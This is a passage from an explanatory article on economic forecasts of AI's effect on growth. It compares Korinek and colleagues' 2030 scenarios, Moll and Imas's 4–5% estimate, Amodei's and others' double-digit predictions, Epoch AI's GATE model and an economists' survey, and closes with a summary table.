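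Even the direction of the effect on growth is uncertain. If people don't buy much more software as it gets cheaper, the Baumol effect would pull growth down instead. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, included this possibility in their forecast.

A much larger omission, which Arnon warns readers about, is any effect of AI on research, new products or new kinds of work. The projection can still show how long adoption might take and how much it might add, but its small long-run effect is not evidence that AI cannot raise the growth rate by improving research.

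### Three scenarios that end in 2030

Korinek and colleagues describe three possible paths for the American economy, without saying how likely each one is. The dollar figures come from the accompanying website, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI in 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP in 2030, at 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
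| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| The same gain as years of 2% growth | 0.8 | 4 | 14 |
| Average extra growth per year since 2024 | 0.3 points | 1.3 points | 4.8 points |
| GDP growth in the final year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The last two rows differ so much because the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. In the extreme scenario, the level and the number of years imply average growth of about 7% a year, less than half the final rate.

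That final rate also depends on very fast investment. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. If the supply of capital responded only a third as strongly to higher returns, GDP would be 21% above the old path instead of 32%.

Korinek and colleagues end their scenarios in 2030 largely because their model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. AI can affect only cognitive work in the model, so leaving out robotics would matter more in longer scenarios. Because the scenarios end there, the same 2030 forecast is consistent with very different levels of later output. If growth fell back to 2% immediately after 2030, output in 2040 would still be 32% above its level without AI. If growth stayed at 15.4%, output in 2040 would be about five times its level without AI.

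According to the website, an economy growing 15% a year doubles every 4.5 years. But the scenario ends with GDP 49% above its 2024 level, and at the same pace it would take almost two more years to reach double the 2024 level.

The model would eventually produce a level effect if it were run unchanged for longer. Cognitive occupations employ 62.4% of workers and labour earns 60% of income, so AI can take over work that accounts for at most 37% of costs. With σ at 0.5, the formulas for partial automation imply that infinitely productive AI would raise output by 60% if displaced workers and machines stayed out of the remaining tasks, and by about 155% if they all moved into them. More investment would raise these figures, but growth would still slow once AI had taken over the cognitive work. Capable robots could remove that limit, so the model cannot establish what happens after 2030.

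Some economists who reviewed a draft considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI speeds up technological progress.

### Why Moll and Imas expect 4–5%

Moll and Imas want people to start with levels because growth rates can make enormous claims look ordinary. At 16.6% a year, a country is ten times as rich after fifteen years and a hundred times as rich after thirty. They add that growth takes time to pick up, so later years have to make up for slow early ones. If growth starts at 2% and climbs steadily, it has to reach about 7% by the fifteenth year for income to double.

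Their own baseline, growth of 4–5% a year for the next ten to fifteen years, implies a large gain. After fifteen years, output would be 34% to 54% higher than if it had grown 2% a year. Even the lower figure slightly exceeds the gain in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, though it would take much longer to reach.

Moll and Imas accept that a standard textbook model can produce double-digit growth. They doubt that the real economy will meet the conditions, and they list five that would all have to hold:

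- Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce. They don't shift their spending to things that machines can't fully supply, such as personal services, or to goods that need scarce materials.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- Cyber incidents caused by AI don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

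The conditions on this list are stricter than fast growth requires in theory. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth passes 15% even though AI does only 30% of tasks and additional research contributes almost nothing. An economy where machines do everything and are cheap enough to build can grow at 20% a year without any new technology.

The first two conditions matter more for how long fast growth lasts, because essential work that people still have to do eventually slows it down. So Moll and Imas have a stronger case against lasting double-digit growth than against a few years of it.

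They have also bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They would win even if growth reached 14%, so winning would be little evidence that 4–5% was a good estimate. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

### Who expects 10% or more?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* describes an essay in which Amodei considers sustained growth of 10–20% plausible once AI meaningfully speeds up science. Ten years of 10–20% growth would make output 2.1 to 5.1 times as high as it would be with 2% growth.

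Faster science could produce lasting growth, but only if research speeds up enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. People would then have to turn the discoveries into products, factories and medical treatments.

Other predictions leave the rate or duration of growth unclear. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. Ten years of 30% growth would make output more than eleven times as large as ten years of 2% growth would. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the advice. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100% a year, but two doublings over the decade would require only 15% a year. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas mentions another prediction by Musk, of double-digit growth within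 12 to 18 months, with no stated duration.

Some economic models produce growth this fast. Korinek and Suh (2024), as summarised by Cunningham, suppose that machines take over every task within twenty years. Growth then rises to about 18% a year because no human tasks remain to slow it down. GATE, a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines investment in computing with automation. Under its default settings, world output grows by 30% a year by 2035.

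GATE's default settings also imply that the best level of AI investment in 2025 was about $25 trillion, roughly four fifths of a year's American output. Actual investment was far lower, so the model's dates are probably too early. Ege Erdil, its lead author, said he didn't expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* recommends the model for its qualitative lessons, not for precise predictions.

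Moll and Imas suspect that people in AI companies see rapid change around them and expect the same of the whole economy. That may explain some of the high forecasts, but it doesn't show that those forecasts are wrong.

### What economists expect by 2050

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI experts, the public and people with a record of accurate forecasting about economic growth in 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. The median economist expected 2.5% a year in both periods. Government and private forecasts were typically around 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

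The survey also asked what would happen if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this "rapid" scenario a 14% chance on average. Under it, the median economist expected growth of 3.3% in the first period and 3.5% in the second, while the median AI expert expected 5.3% in the second.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, converts the economists' growth rates into levels of GDP. American GDP in 2050 would be $43.7 trillion with 2.5% annual growth and $54.7 trillion, or 25% more, with 3.5%. The conversion assumes the same growth rate every year, although the survey asked about only ten of those years.

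An extra point of growth that is still there after twenty years could equally be a growth effect or a slow one-time gain, since nobody was asked about the years after 2050. The economists were also very unsure. The median economist's 80% range for the second period ran from 1% to 7%, which covers almost everything from a slowdown to the fastest five years of American growth since the Second World War.

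Models of full automation suggest much faster growth if machines can do most work. But the scenario described what AI could do in 2030, not how widely firms would use it. Many economists mentioned slow adoption, an ageing population and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. Some pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. That record is weak evidence about a scenario in which machines surpass people at most tasks, because no past economy had such machines.

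Karger and colleagues found that forecasters disagree about the long run mainly because they have different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, whereas Cunningham had argued that they mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. Moll and Imas are consistent with that finding, since they are as confident as Amodei that AI's capabilities will grow explosively.

The survey ended in February 2026, before much of that year's progress in AI. In August, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030 and how widely people would use it. This survey also stops at 2030. When they ran each person's answers through their model, the median result was GDP 8.6% higher than it would be without AI, close to the substantial scenario.

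### The forecasts side by side

The table shows each forecast as a level and an average annual rate. Rows marked TFP leave out the extra output from additional investment, so the matching gains in GDP would be larger. Aghion and Bunel, for example, multiply TFP gains by about 1.5 to get the long-run gain in output per worker.

| Forecast | Level above the comparison path | Time taken | Average extra growth per year | Growth afterwards |
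|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% (TFP) | 10 years | 0.07 points | Not stated |
| Aghion and Bunel | 6.8% (TFP) | 10 years | 0.68 points | Old rate, unless AI automates research |
| Arnon | 1.5%, later 3.7% | 10 years, later 50 | 0.15 points, later 0.07 | Under 0.04 extra points permanently |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 44% | 20 years | 1.8 points | One extra point permanently |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 1.6% | 6 years | 0.3 points | Not stated |
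| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 8.3% | 6 years | 1.3 points | Not stated |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 32% | 6 years | 4.8 points | Not stated |
| Moll and Imas | 34–54% | 15 years | 2–3 points | Not stated |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid AI progress | 25% | Until 2050 | 1 point | Not stated |
| Amodei, 10–20% growth | 2.1 to 5.1 times as high | 10 years, as an example | 8–18 points | "Sustained", with no end date |

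*The comparison path is 2% growth for Moll and Imas and for Amodei, and the economists' own main forecast for Karger and colleagues. Elsewhere it is each forecast's path without AI.*

Arnon's forecast and the one by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek both estimate how much AI will permanently raise growth, but the second estimate is more than 25 times as large as the first. Both start from a similar calculation about tasks. They differ because Arnon leaves out innovation, while Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek assume it will add a full percentage point to growth every year. Neither estimate comes from a model of how AI would change research.
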